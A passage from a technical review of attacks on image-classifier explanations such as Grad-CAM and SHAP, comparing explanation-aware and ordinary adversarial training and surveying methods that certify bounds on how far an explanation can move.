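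| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Changed | Ignored |
| Explanation-preserving | Changed | Kept |
| Prediction-preserving | Kept | Changed |
| Dual | Changed | Changed |

Work on attributional robustness mostly addresses the prediction-preserving attack. The dual attack may be more dangerous in practice, because a plausible false explanation can lead an analyst to accept a false prediction. In the two attacks that change the explanation, the attacker either makes the map as different as possible from the original or pushes it towards a chosen target. The target in the main experiments was a bright square, which looks nothing like a normal map for these images.

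Each attack that involves the explanation uses projected gradient descent to minimise

(1 − γ) · (prediction loss) + γ · (explanation loss)

For a targeted prediction-preserving attack, the explanation loss is the mean squared difference between the attacked image's map and the square. The prediction loss grows as the network's prediction moves away from the correct class.

Hahnemann and colleagues worked to make the attacks strong. Their first version of the dual attack maximised the classification loss. That loss has no upper limit, so it outweighed the explanation loss, and the attack imposed the square on only 23% of images. When they targeted the most probable wrong class instead, it succeeded on 99%. They also found that the attack on the prediction succeeded after relatively few steps, but the map needed at least 200 to come as close to the square as it would get, so they used 500.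 That is at least five times as many as in the original tests of RAR and FAR, though those tests attacked Integrated Gradients, which may behave differently. They also tuned the step size and γ separately for each defended network, as an attacker with full knowledge of the model would.

### Measuring the damage

The fooling rate is the share of images on which the attacker succeeds in imposing the target. Seven people judged whether each map in a sample was close to the square, and Hahnemann and colleagues chose the cut-off for success that best matched the majority's judgements, a mean squared error of 0.084. With map values between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to every pixel being off by 0.29.

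Vulnerability is the mean squared error between a network's maps before and after an attack. It doesn't require a target, so it also works for attacks designed only to change the map as much as possible.

Fidelity is the mean squared error between the original network's map and the defended network's map of the same clean image. Lower values are better for both vulnerability and fidelity, so "low fidelity" here means that the defence has changed the explanations very little. Measuring fidelity reveals networks that achieve low vulnerability by giving much the same map for every image.

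### Ordinary and explanation-aware training

Three of the methods are forms of adversarial training that ignore explanations. Write x̃ for the attacked image, f for the network's class probabilities and L for the classification loss. Their training losses are

PGD-AT: L(x̃)

TRADES: L(x) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

MART: L′(x̃) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) · (1 − p)

PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates two sources of error. The first term of its loss deals with clean images that the network misclassifies, and the second with images that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a small perturbation pushes them across. The parameter λ sets the balance between accuracy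 and robustness.

MART (2020) multiplies the KL term by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the clean image. The term therefore counts for 0.1 of its value when p is 0.9 and for 0.8 when p is 0.2, which concentrates training on images that the network classifies poorly even before an attack. L′ is a variant of the usual classification loss.

Hahnemann and colleagues also built explanation-aware versions of all three, marked with an X. X-PGD-AT adds a penalty on the distance between the attacked image's map and the original network's map of the clean image. They regard this as FAR applied to Grad-CAM. X-TRADES adds one penalty that keeps the clean maps close to the original network's and another that keeps the attacked maps close to the clean ones. X-MART uses similar penalties, weighted as in MART. To include RAR, they replaced its Integrated Gradients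 penalty with the distance between the Grad-CAM maps of the clean and attacked images.

The explanation-aware methods trained on the kind of attack they would later face. The ordinary methods trained only on seven-step attacks on the prediction.

### Results for prediction-preserving attacks

The table gives the results for the attack that keeps the prediction and imposes the square, averaged over three networks for each method.

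| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Vulnerability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.163 | 0.000 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| X-PGD-AT (FAR) | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.065 | 0.099 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.041 | 0.095 |
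| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.059 | 0.108 |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly eliminated the attack, while RAR and the FAR equivalent gave almost no protection against it. ATEX and CRC were in between, though CRC's fooling rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points. When the attacker tried only to change the map as much as possible, the undefended network's vulnerability was 0.329. The three ordinary methods reduced it to between 0.017 and 0.023, but it was still 0.294 with RAR and 0.303 with the FAR equivalent.

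Protecting the explanations lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 points, from about 92% to between 75% and 80%. Few people who run a classifier would accept that loss just to stabilise its explanations. It makes more sense for someone who also needs robust predictions, because ordinary adversarial training helps with both, although it protects predictions only partially. Under the dual attack with the square, the attacker could no longer impose the square on the networks trained by the ordinary methods, but these networks classified only 32% to 38% of images correctly.

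These methods appear to alter the clean explanations more than Hahnemann and colleagues say. The paper calls the change minimal, but in its own results PGD-AT has a fidelity of 0.044, more than half the error at which people stopped seeing a map as the square. The correlation between the old and new maps is about 0.73. Someone used to the original network's maps would probably notice the difference.

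### The attack used in training

RAR and FAR did badly only when trained on prediction-preserving attacks. Hahnemann and colleagues also trained each explanation-aware method on the other kinds of attack and tested every combination. The next table shows the fooling rate for the same prediction-preserving test as before, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Trained on prediction-preserving attacks | Trained on dual attacks |
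|---|---|---|
| X-PGD-AT (FAR) | 99.9% (71.0%) | 1.3% (77.8%) |
| X-TRADES | 0.2% (88.1%) | 0.0% (81.4%) |
| X-MART | 69.2% (83.5%) | 0.0% (80.4%) |
| RAR | 98.3% (87.1%) | 0.4% (82.1%) |

With dual attacks in training, RAR is about as resistant as TRADES and two points more accurate. This is probably because prediction-preserving attacks push the network towards the correct class, which makes the attacked training images easy to classify. The network therefore does not learn to resist changes to its predictions, and any protection has to come from the explanation penalty alone. Hahnemann and colleagues also report that, for these attacks, their search for training settings gave unsatisfactory results with every explanation-aware method except X-TRADES. The worst scores in the comparison may therefore be due to poor tuning.

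A dual attack is also closer to the original design of RAR, because the inner maximisation in its IG-SUM-NORM loss amounts to an untargeted dual attack. The joint form of FAR resembles a dual attack too. RAR trained on untargeted dual attacks had a fooling rate of 0.5%, a clean accuracy of 80.0% and a vulnerability of 0.031 when the attacker tried to change the map as much as possible. By that last measure it was slightly less robust than the ordinary methods, but far from the failure in the main results.

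This weakens the headline finding. Explanation-aware training does mostly protect explanations if the training attack also threatens the prediction, but the experiments show that it adds little to the protection ordinary adversarial training already gives. Its advantage is a few points of clean accuracy, which Hahnemann and colleagues acknowledge.

X-TRADES is an exception to the pattern. Networks trained with it on prediction-preserving attacks had the lowest vulnerability in the comparison and lost less than four points of clean accuracy, but an attack on their predictions alone reduced their accuracy to under 10%. Like the AAT networks of Ivankay and colleagues, they kept their explanations stable but not their predictions. They were also less protected against untargeted dual attacks, with a vulnerability of 0.068, compared with 0.018 for networks trained with X-TRADES on those attacks.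 X-TRADES may still be the best of these defences for an owner who worries only about false explanations of correct predictions.

### Cost and unfamiliar targets

Explanation-aware training took about six times as long as ordinary adversarial training. On two graphics cards, one pass through the training data took 91 to 96 seconds with the ordinary methods and 589 to 612 seconds with RAR and the X versions. The attacks account for most of the difference, since each runs for 200 steps instead of 7 and computes and differentiates a Grad-CAM map at every step.

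CRC took 120 seconds per pass, and Hahnemann and colleagues used 200 passes, as its inventors had. That adds up to almost seven hours, compared with about 15 minutes for ten passes of PGD-AT. ATEX took 757 seconds per pass, so its 200 passes add up to about 42 hours.

To test whether training on one false explanation protects a network against others, Hahnemann and colleagues trained networks on dual attacks that highlighted the left half of the image and tested them on attacks that highlighted the right half, and vice versa. The fooling rate never exceeded 1.0%. For RAR trained on the left-half target, it was 0.2% against that target and 0.7% against the right-half one. Defenders therefore don't seem to need to guess which false explanation an attacker will choose. The ordinary methods are further evidence of this, because they involve no training against false explanations.

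All these targets are large, simple shapes. An attacker might want a subtler change, such as moving the highlight from a suspicious part of a scan to a neighbouring part that looks harmless. The fooling rate for a square is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed. The vulnerability scores are more informative because they bound how far the attack moved the map on average, but the average can be low even if the map moved a lot on a few images.

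### Why would the plain method win?

Hahnemann and colleagues say the reasons are unclear. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 is only a partial explanation, because large changes can cancel in the sum that adversarial training controls, and Grad-CAM has a similar weakness in this network.

ResNet20 computes each class score by averaging the activation maps of its last layer over the image and taking a weighted sum of the averages. The values in a Grad-CAM map of that score add up to the score, apart from a constant. Suppose the map has a value of 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. Moving the 4 to the bottom right corner would leave the class score unchanged but give the user a different explanation. Training for robust predictions doesn't directly discourage such a shift, but the trained networks were resistant to it.

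The perturbations that move the highlight may rely on the same fragile image features as those that change the prediction. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore such features, so it would defend against both attacks. The results mostly fit this explanation, because every method that trained on attacks on the prediction produced robust maps. X-TRADES fits less well, since it protected the maps but left the predictions easy to attack. Robust predictions are therefore not necessary to stabilise Grad-CAM, though they may be enough.

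### How much weight the comparison can bear

The study covers one attribution method, one architecture and one dataset of images 32 pixels wide. The researchers restricted its scope to limit computation. They expect the findings to generalise but have not tested this. They have submitted the working paper to the IEEE, and a search found no peer-reviewed version.

Training length also differed between methods. The ordinary methods had ten passes through the data, while ATEX and CRC had 200. The paper is inconsistent about the explanation-aware methods. The main text describes tuning runs of three passes, with three more for the best candidates, and seems to treat three as the normal length, but an appendix gives ten.

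A difference in batch size may matter more. The X versions processed 1,000 images per update and the ordinary methods 128, so the ordinary methods updated their parameters almost eight times as often in each pass. With 40,000 training images, ten passes at a batch size of 1,000 give 400 updates. Large batches make gradients less noisy, but that is very few updates for a method whose inventors found it hard to optimise. The researchers fixed the batch size in advance instead of including it in their search, so we can't tell from the results how much it affected the X versions.

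ATEX and CRC had a different disadvantage. Hahnemann and colleagues copied the settings for both methods from earlier work that had not used Grad-CAM, without retuning them, and neither method trains on deliberate attacks. The results are a good reason for caution about using either method as published, but they don't show how well the underlying ideas could work with Grad-CAM.

The comparison also did not test the alignment method of Singh and colleagues, the penalties of Sarkar and colleagues, R2ET, the Hessian penalties, or the large learning rates of Mehrpanah and colleagues. Each of these defences should now have to beat adversarial training, preferably in its full form instead of the fast single-step version used to test R2ET.

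### The opposite result from 2019

Chen and colleagues had found that IG-SUM-NORM beat ordinary adversarial training on both top-k intersection and Kendall's tau on all four of their datasets. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Chen and colleagues | Hahnemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Digits, clothing, traffic signs, flowers | CIFAR-10 |
| Attribution | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
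| RAR penalty | Size of the attribution of the change in loss | Distance between the two maps |
| Attack in training | Raises the loss and changes the attribution (IG-SUM-NORM) | One version for each kind of attack |
| Attack in testing | Displaces the top-ranked pixels | Imposes a target or changes the map as much as possible |
| Steps in testing | 50 to 100 | 500, with settings tuned for each network |
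| Measure | Overlap and order of pixels | Mean squared error and fooling rate |

The training attack explains the most striking part of the conflict, RAR's fooling rate of 98.3%, but not why RAR clearly beats adversarial training in one study and only matches it in the other. The attribution method seems the most likely cause of that difference. Integrated Gradients scores every pixel separately, so a perturbation can reorder thousands of pixels within the same petal and sharply reduce the top-k intersection. For a CIFAR-10 image, the last layer of ResNet20 has a grid of only 8 by 8 cells. Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the image, so it doesn't show changes within a cell. RAR may therefore be correcting a kind of instability that Grad-CAM cannot show.

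Singh and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether adversarial training protects Integrated Gradients in general. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, an undefended network kept 60.43% of its top pixels under attack, while an adversarially trained one kept only 39.67%. Kendall's tau was about the same for both. On their other three datasets, adversarial training improved both measures by a wide margin.

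Another apparent point in RAR's favour comes from a 2022 workshop paper, *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, by Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian. It describes a trade-off in which adversarially trained networks produce maps that outline the object well but change under attack, while RAR networks produce stable maps that outline it badly. All ten people in a user study agreed that the RAR maps they saw did not match the object.

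However, the evidence for the first half of that trade-off is not new, because the paper's figures for adversarial training and RAR on the usual measures are identical to those of Chen and colleagues on all four datasets. The two papers therefore provide one measurement of how the methods compare and should not be counted as two studies against one. Gali and colleagues add a combined method, which keeps RAR's penalty and also trains the network to imitate the gradient maps of an adversarially trained teacher. Starting from an adversarially trained network, this method raised the top-k intersection on Flower from 55.87% to 65.24%, about the same as RAR's 66.33%.

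Settling the conflict would require attacking both the Grad-CAM maps and the Integrated Gradients maps of the same trained networks. Hahnemann and colleagues left other attribution methods to future work because of the computation required.

### The choice of measure

The ranking of the defences depends on the measure. X-MART has a lower vulnerability than ATEX, 0.041 against 0.067, but the attacker succeeded in imposing the square on more of its images, 69.2% against 30.8%. Vulnerability measures the distance from the defended network's own clean map, and X-MART had already changed its clean maps considerably, so an attacker may not have had to move them as far.

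Measures of distance can disagree about individual maps as well. Hahnemann and colleagues compared sample maps with the square using mean squared error and the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical. A map with an error of 0.03 had an SSIM of 0.69, while one with an error of 0.04 had an SSIM of 0.81. Which of the two better imitates the square therefore depends on the measure used.

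Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that part of the apparent fragility comes from the measures themselves, and propose versions that account for pixel location. Suppose the nine highest-scored pixels form a 3 × 3 patch, and a perturbation moves the patch one pixel to the right and one pixel down. Only four of the original pixels remain in the top nine, so the top-k intersection is 44%, even though a person would probably say the two maps highlight the same thing. A measure that accepted any top pixel within one step of the original, diagonals included, would give 100%.

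This is relevant to the conflict between the two studies. If much of RAR's advantage comes from preventing shifts of a pixel or two, that advantage would be smaller under a location-aware measure and would barely show in a coarse map such as Grad-CAM. How much shift a measure should tolerate depends on the use, though. A small shift is harmless in a photograph of a flower, but in a scan with two small lesions next to each other, it could move the highlight from one lesion to the other.

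Gali and colleagues changed the verdict in another way, by multiplying the stability of a map by its quality, which they measured as agreement with the map of an adversarially trained network. On Flower, RAR led adversarial training in top-k intersection by 66.33% to 55.87%, but after the multiplication it trailed by 33.67% to 55.87%. Adversarial training keeps its full score because it is compared with itself, so the reversal is built into the measure. With the outline of the object as the reference, adversarial training still came out ahead, but by the much smaller margins of 58.69% to 54.89% on MNIST and 42.85% to 40.25% on Fashion-MNIST.

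A more radical proposal is to stop using adversarial attacks to measure robustness. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that with such measures, an attribution method's score depends on how robust the model's predictions are. It instead compares the attributions of inputs that the model treats as similar. This is a reasonable way to compare attribution methods on a given model, but it can't replace attacks for finding out whether someone could manipulate an explanation, because an attacker can look for inputs that the comparison would never include.

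### Small networks and larger ones

Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks have more robust attributions on smaller datasets, but the advantage disappears on larger ones. If the same is true of Grad-CAM, the main result of the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10 may not hold on a larger dataset such as ImageNet. The finding isn't evidence for RAR either, since the experiments on RAR used small datasets as well.

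All the networks in these experiments are small by current standards. ResNet20 has roughly 270,000 parameters. Singh and colleagues tested their alignment method, including against deliberate attacks, on a WRN-28-10, which has about 36 million. The largest network in any attack test described so far is the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million, while many language models have over a thousand times as many. Mehrpanah and colleagues tried large learning rates on ViT-B/16, but its gradient maps were hard to disturb even without a defence, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a large model that needed it.

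Language models also pose a different problem, because an attacker cannot change a word by an imperceptible amount. Hahnemann and colleagues cite attacks on the explanations of text classifiers from 2021 and 2022. A defence for text would need its own definition of a small perturbation, since the bound of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 has no obvious equivalent for a sentence.

Testing a defence properly may be harder to scale up than training with it. Hahnemann and colleagues estimate that repeating their study would take about 16,320 hours, or almost two years, on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They evaluated 435 networks, and most of the computation went into tuning the attacks for each one.

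## Guaranteed bounds on how far an explanation can move

When Hahnemann and colleagues improved their first dual attack, its success rate rose from 23% to 99%. Someone who had tested the explanations with only the first version might have thought them fairly safe.

An attack gives only a lower limit on the worst possible damage, because a better attack might do more. A certificate gives an upper limit by proving that no perturbation within a stated size can change the explanation by more than a stated amount, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature bound and the safe distance in the R2ET paper have this form, but neither gave a usable number for a trained deep network. Other methods give usable numbers, though some certify a property that an attacker may not care about.

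### Intervals forwards and backwards

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the input gradient with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is sure to contain it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) had used this technique to prove that a network's predictions were robust, computing the ranges forwards from the input to the output. Wicker and colleagues also compute them backwards, through the calculation of the gradient.

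A network with two neurons can compute the max function. The first neuron computes ReLU(x₂) and the second computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The network outputs their sum, which equals max(x₁, x₂) when x₂ is not negative. Suppose an attacker can change each feature of the input (1.00, 0.99) by up to ε. The forward pass gives the range of each neuron's input. These ranges determine the possible slopes, because a ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. The backward pass then combines the slopes into scores, where the score of x₁ is the slope of the second neuron and the score of x₂ is the slope of the first minus the slope of the second.

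| Quantity | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first neuron, x₂ | 0.989 to 0.991 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Input to the second neuron, x₁ − x₂ | 0.008 to 0.012 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Slope of the first neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the second neuron | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score of x₂ | 0 | 0 to 1 |

With ε = 0.001, the gradient is (1, 0) for every permitted input, so no attack can change it. With ε = 0.01, the calculation gives each score a range of 0 to 1. These ranges include the gradient (0, 1), which the input (0.99, 1.00) produces, but also (1, 1), which no input produces. Both scores depend on the slope of the second neuron and always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. The ranges therefore include every possible gradient but may also include impossible ones, and in a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer.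 If a certificate fails, an attack may exist or the calculation may be too loose.

Wicker and colleagues certify a network against a particular false explanation by finding the gradient within the ranges that is closest to the attacker's target. If even that gradient is too far from the target to count as a success, no attack of the permitted size can succeed. For an attacker who only wants to change the explanation, they check the gradient furthest from the original. Calculating the ranges takes about as much computation as four forward passes through the network.

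The same method can allow for changes to the model. If each weight of the second neuron can vary by 2.5%, the neuron's input at (1.00, 0.99) lies between −0.040 and 0.060, so a small change to the weights might switch the neuron off. This certificate covers only weights within the stated range, and an owner who retrains a model to deceive can choose weights outside that range.

### Training for a certificate

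Wicker and colleagues also add the total width of the gradient's ranges to the training loss. This is a form of robust optimisation in which an upper bound replaces the inner maximum. RAR searches for the worst perturbation with an attack and may underestimate the harm, whereas interval training overestimates it. Interval training may therefore penalise a network for gradients that can never occur.

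The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region, which means the network is linear there. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, a strong enough penalty turned the whole network into a linear classifier. A linear model can't learn most tasks well, so the method would probably reduce accuracy on harder data.

In the experiments, the training method did not reduce accuracy on two financial tables, Adult and German Credit, where the attacker tried to push gender into the five most important features. On medical images 28 pixels wide, accuracy fell by 3% for chest X-rays, 5% for skin conditions and 20% for blood cells, though the share of blood cell images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the targets were small squares in the corners of the image. An ordinary network withstood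 attacks on the X-rays well, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify its explanations.

The most striking certificate is for MNIST, where Wicker and colleagues proved that, for some fully connected networks, no possible image would move the explanation into a corner. Accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the perturbation size used in training. The guarantee rules out only a few particular false explanations, and a different one might still serve an attacker's purpose. For untargeted attacks, Wicker and colleagues chose by eye a limit on how much the gradient could change, setting it at twice the original gradient's length. This is very lenient, since reversing the sign of every score changes the gradient by exactly that much.

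Training for certified predictions also helped, reducing the average width of the gradient's ranges on the X-rays from 10.199 to 0.026. Wicker and colleagues report that training for certified explanations was better still, by two orders of magnitude. Training for robust predictions therefore produced most of the improvement, as in the 2026 comparison, but training on the explanation itself added much more than it did there.

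### Averaging over noise

Interval arithmetic requires details of every layer of the network. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and, like SmoothGrad, averages the results over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes slowly as the input changes, because the noisy copies of nearby inputs have largely overlapping distributions. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) applied this idea to saliency maps.

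Suppose an attribution method gives every feature a score between 0 and 1. Let aᵢ be the average score of feature i when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Levine and colleagues prove that moving the input by a distance ρ changes Φ⁻¹(aᵢ) by at most ρ/σ. In the worst case, feature i falls by that much while feature j rises by as much, so i stays ahead of j if

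Φ⁻¹(aᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(aⱼ) ≥ 2ρ/σ

With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.3. A feature with an average score of 0.60 is then certain to stay ranked above every feature that now scores 0.48 or less.

A similar rule certifies top-k intersection. If the i-th highest feature is certain to stay ahead of the (2k − i)-th and everything below it, at least i of the top k features will remain in the top k. For example, take k = 3 and i = 2, so that the two highest features are certain to stay ahead of the fourth and all lower ones. If only one of the original top three remained, two other features would have to enter, and at least one of them would come from fifth place or lower. The two highest features would outrank that one, so both would also be in the new top three, which contradicts the assumption that only one remained.

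In practice, a program has to estimate the averages from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate must allow for estimation error. For an ImageNet picture of 150,528 colour values, using the 50 copies recommended for SmoothGrad would require an allowance of 0.395 for each score at 95% confidence. The scores of two pixels would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before anyone could certify their order. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the allowance to 0.031.

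Even then, the certificates for SmoothGrad guaranteed almost nothing. Levine and colleagues therefore modified the method to create Sparsified SmoothGrad, which gives a score of 1 to a fixed share of pixels with the largest gradients in each noisy copy and 0 to the rest. A pixel's average score is the share of noisy copies in which it scored 1, and this spreads the scores out enough to certify. On ImageNet, with a pretrained ResNet-50 and the top 20% of scores, this gave useful certificates for a total perturbation of length 0.03.

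A map may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. When Levine and colleagues attacked a slightly relaxed version of their method on CIFAR-10, it was about as robust as Quadratic SmoothGrad, a variant that averages squared gradients. Yet the best certificate they could find for Quadratic SmoothGrad guaranteed only 0.023% of the top pixels.

They also tested whether adversarial training protects plain gradient maps. After an attack on a small MNIST network, 58.5% of the top quarter of pixels remained with adversarial training and 57.3% without it. Training directly against attacks on the explanation raised this to over 80%, with a slight loss of accuracy. This is further evidence that the main finding of the 2026 comparison may not extend from Grad-CAM to maps that score each pixel separately.

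### From a significance test to a certificate

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) also adds noise to the input but uses the median score instead of the average. Its method, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), tests whether a feature's median score is above a threshold that the user chooses. If the median were below the threshold, each noisy copy would have at most an even chance of exceeding it. The chance of at least nine of ten copies doing so would be at most 11/1,024, or about 1%, so nine out of ten is good evidence that the feature is important. Eight out of ten just misses the usual 5% level, since the chance could be as high as 5.5%.

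The test makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It suits methods like LIME, which samples at random and so can produce different maps for the same image. MeTFA can also calculate a confidence interval for the median and average the scores within it, which gives a smoothed map that a few extreme values cannot distort.

MeTFA's probabilities concern random noise around the input it receives. If an attacker has already altered that input, the test can correctly find that the false explanation is stable under noise. Gan and colleagues say that MeTFA helps defend against attacks on explanations, including attacks adapted to it. In one example, it recovered a plausible map for a picture of an abacus after an attack had made the original map irrelevant. These results are encouraging, but a better attack might still succeed.

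With Gaussian noise, the theorem of Levine and colleagues would supply the missing step. If a pixel exceeds the threshold in a share p of all noisy copies, that share remains at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ) after the input moves by ρ. The median therefore stays above the threshold as long as ρ is at most σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this distance is 0.32. In practice, p must be estimated from samples, so a certificate would use a lower confidence limit for p and cover a somewhat shorter distance.

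*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds certificates of this kind by treating attribution as image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Randomised smoothing can certify that a classifier's most probable label will not change within some radius, which depends on the noise and on how much more probable that label is than the next. Applying this to each pixel separately shows which parts of the map are guaranteed. The certificate from Levine and colleagues guarantees how many of the top pixels will remain but not which ones, so a doctor looking at one suspicious spot on a scan would learn more from the pixel-level version.

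### Certifying the prediction instead of the map

Some certificates described as stability guarantees for attributions concern whether the prediction changes, not how far the explanation moves. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, reduce an attribution to a set of selected features and show the classifier only those, with everything else set to zero. They call the explanation stable if adding more features does not change the prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP had selected, but adding one more patch changed the prediction to axolotl.

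Their method, multiplicative smoothing, hides features at random. Each feature stays visible with probability λ, and the smoothed classifier averages the predictions over many such masks. Adding one feature to the explanation can matter only when the mask leaves it visible, so it changes any class probability by at most λ. The prediction therefore cannot change until the number of added features exceeds

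r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes. If λ is 1/8 and the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, r is 3.4, so the user can add any three features.

Xue and colleagues divided each ImageNet picture into 64 patches. Since p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1, the formula with λ = 1/8 can certify at most four of them. Smaller values of λ raise this limit but hide more of the picture. At λ = 1/8, the classifier receives on average only two patches of a 16-patch explanation. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, especially for ResNet50, while transformers were less affected by missing patches.

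These certificates hold with certainty, because Xue and colleagues use a small set of carefully chosen masks and calculate the average exactly, typically from 64 predictions. But the certificates are probably far from tight. When they searched for additions that would change the prediction, the explanations often withstood additions of up to half the image.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid most of these drawbacks by settling for a weaker guarantee. They try random additions of up to r features to estimate the share of all such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. This works with any classifier and any r, and needs no smoothing. Estimating the share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples, however many features the model has. Mild smoothing can still help, since in theory it moves the guaranteed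 minimum share closer to 1. With λ = ½, for example, a minimum of 0.8 would rise to 0.9.

If a high share of additions leave the prediction unchanged, that is reassuring when additions are random, but an attacker would choose them and needs only one that changes the prediction. Suppose an explanation consists of 16 of an image's 64 patches. There are 213,053 ways to add up to four of the others. If the prediction stays the same after each of 299 random additions, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all additions would change it. That still allows for up to 2,130 additions that an attacker could use.

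Neither method limits how far the explanation moves when someone alters the image. An attacker could make SHAP select a completely different set of patches, and the new set might also be stable in this sense. These certificates instead provide evidence that the selected features are enough to produce the prediction.

### Methods that remove features

SHAP, LIME and similar methods score features by removing them, without using the gradient. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that this makes it easier to bound how far their explanations can move.

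Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. If removed features take fixed baseline values, the same limit applies to every prediction made from a subset of the features. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such predictions, so it can change by at most twice as much as one prediction. For d features, this gives

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

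For the max function, L is 1 and d is 2. When the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the bound limits the change in the Shapley values to 0.040. They change by 0.014, while the gradient changes by 1.41. A limit on how fast the output changes is enough to bound a removal-based map, but bounding a gradient map requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which the max function does not have.

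The bound depends on how the method removes features. It stays the same if the removed features take values drawn from the whole dataset. But some versions of SHAP draw only values that are realistic given the remaining features, so a small change in income might change which debts are realistic, and therefore the scores. For these versions, Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the realistic values can change. For two standardised Gaussian features and B = 1, the extra term is about 3.1 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 10 at a correlation of 0.99.

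Realistic values help when the model changes instead of the input. If two models' outputs never differ by more than D, their Shapley values for the same input differ by at most 2√d · D, where d is the number of features. With baseline values or values drawn at random, the outputs must be this close on every possible input, including absurd ones such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the present job. With realistic values, they must be this close only on inputs that could occur. Suppose two loan models with four features differ by at most 0.01 for realistic applicants but by up to 1 for impossible ones. The guaranteed limit is 0.04 if SHAP uses realistic values and 4 if it doesn't. An owner who wants to disguise a model can exploit this difference.

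These bounds assume that the method calculates its scores exactly, though Lin and colleagues also extend their analysis to sampling. They call the bounds conservative, because L has to hold everywhere and finding it for a realistic network takes a lot of computation. They recommend weight decay, which tends to lower L. On a wine-quality dataset and on MNIST, networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley values.

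### Certified sizes and attack sizes

A certificate is of little use if it covers only perturbations much smaller than an attacker would make. The methods limit different things, so their figures are not directly comparable:

| Source | What the certificate limits | Size of the change it covers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | Movement of the gradient towards a target, or away from the original | 0.025 per pixel value, or 2.5% per weight, on medical images | Certain |
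| Levine and colleagues | Loss of features from the top k | 0.03 for the whole image | 95% |
| Xue and colleagues | Changes of prediction when features join the explanation | At most 1/(2λ) features | Certain |
| Jin and colleagues | The share of additions that change the prediction | Any number of features | Chosen by the user |
| Lin and colleagues | Movement of removal-based scores | Any, but the limit grows with the change | Certain |

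The attacks on ImageNet by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every colour value by 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. If all 150,528 values change by that much, the perturbation has length 12.2 when colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is about 400 times the length that Levine and colleagues certified. Their certificate would cover a change of slightly less than 8 to a single colour value, with the rest of the picture unchanged.

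More noise would not close this gap. Even for two pixels with average scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula guarantees their order only up to a distance of 2.33σ. Covering a length of 12.2 would take a σ of at least 5.2, over five times the range from black to white, which would destroy the picture. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 colour values, so the same attack has a length of 1.74 and would require a σ of 0.75, which would still obscure most images. The noise needed for a large radius also blurs the map, because the average includes many copies in which the network can barely detect the object.

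The removal-based bound has a similar limit. A class probability cannot change by more than 1, so the bound adds nothing once L times the length of the perturbation reaches 1. For a perturbation of length 12.2, it would help only if L were below about 0.08.

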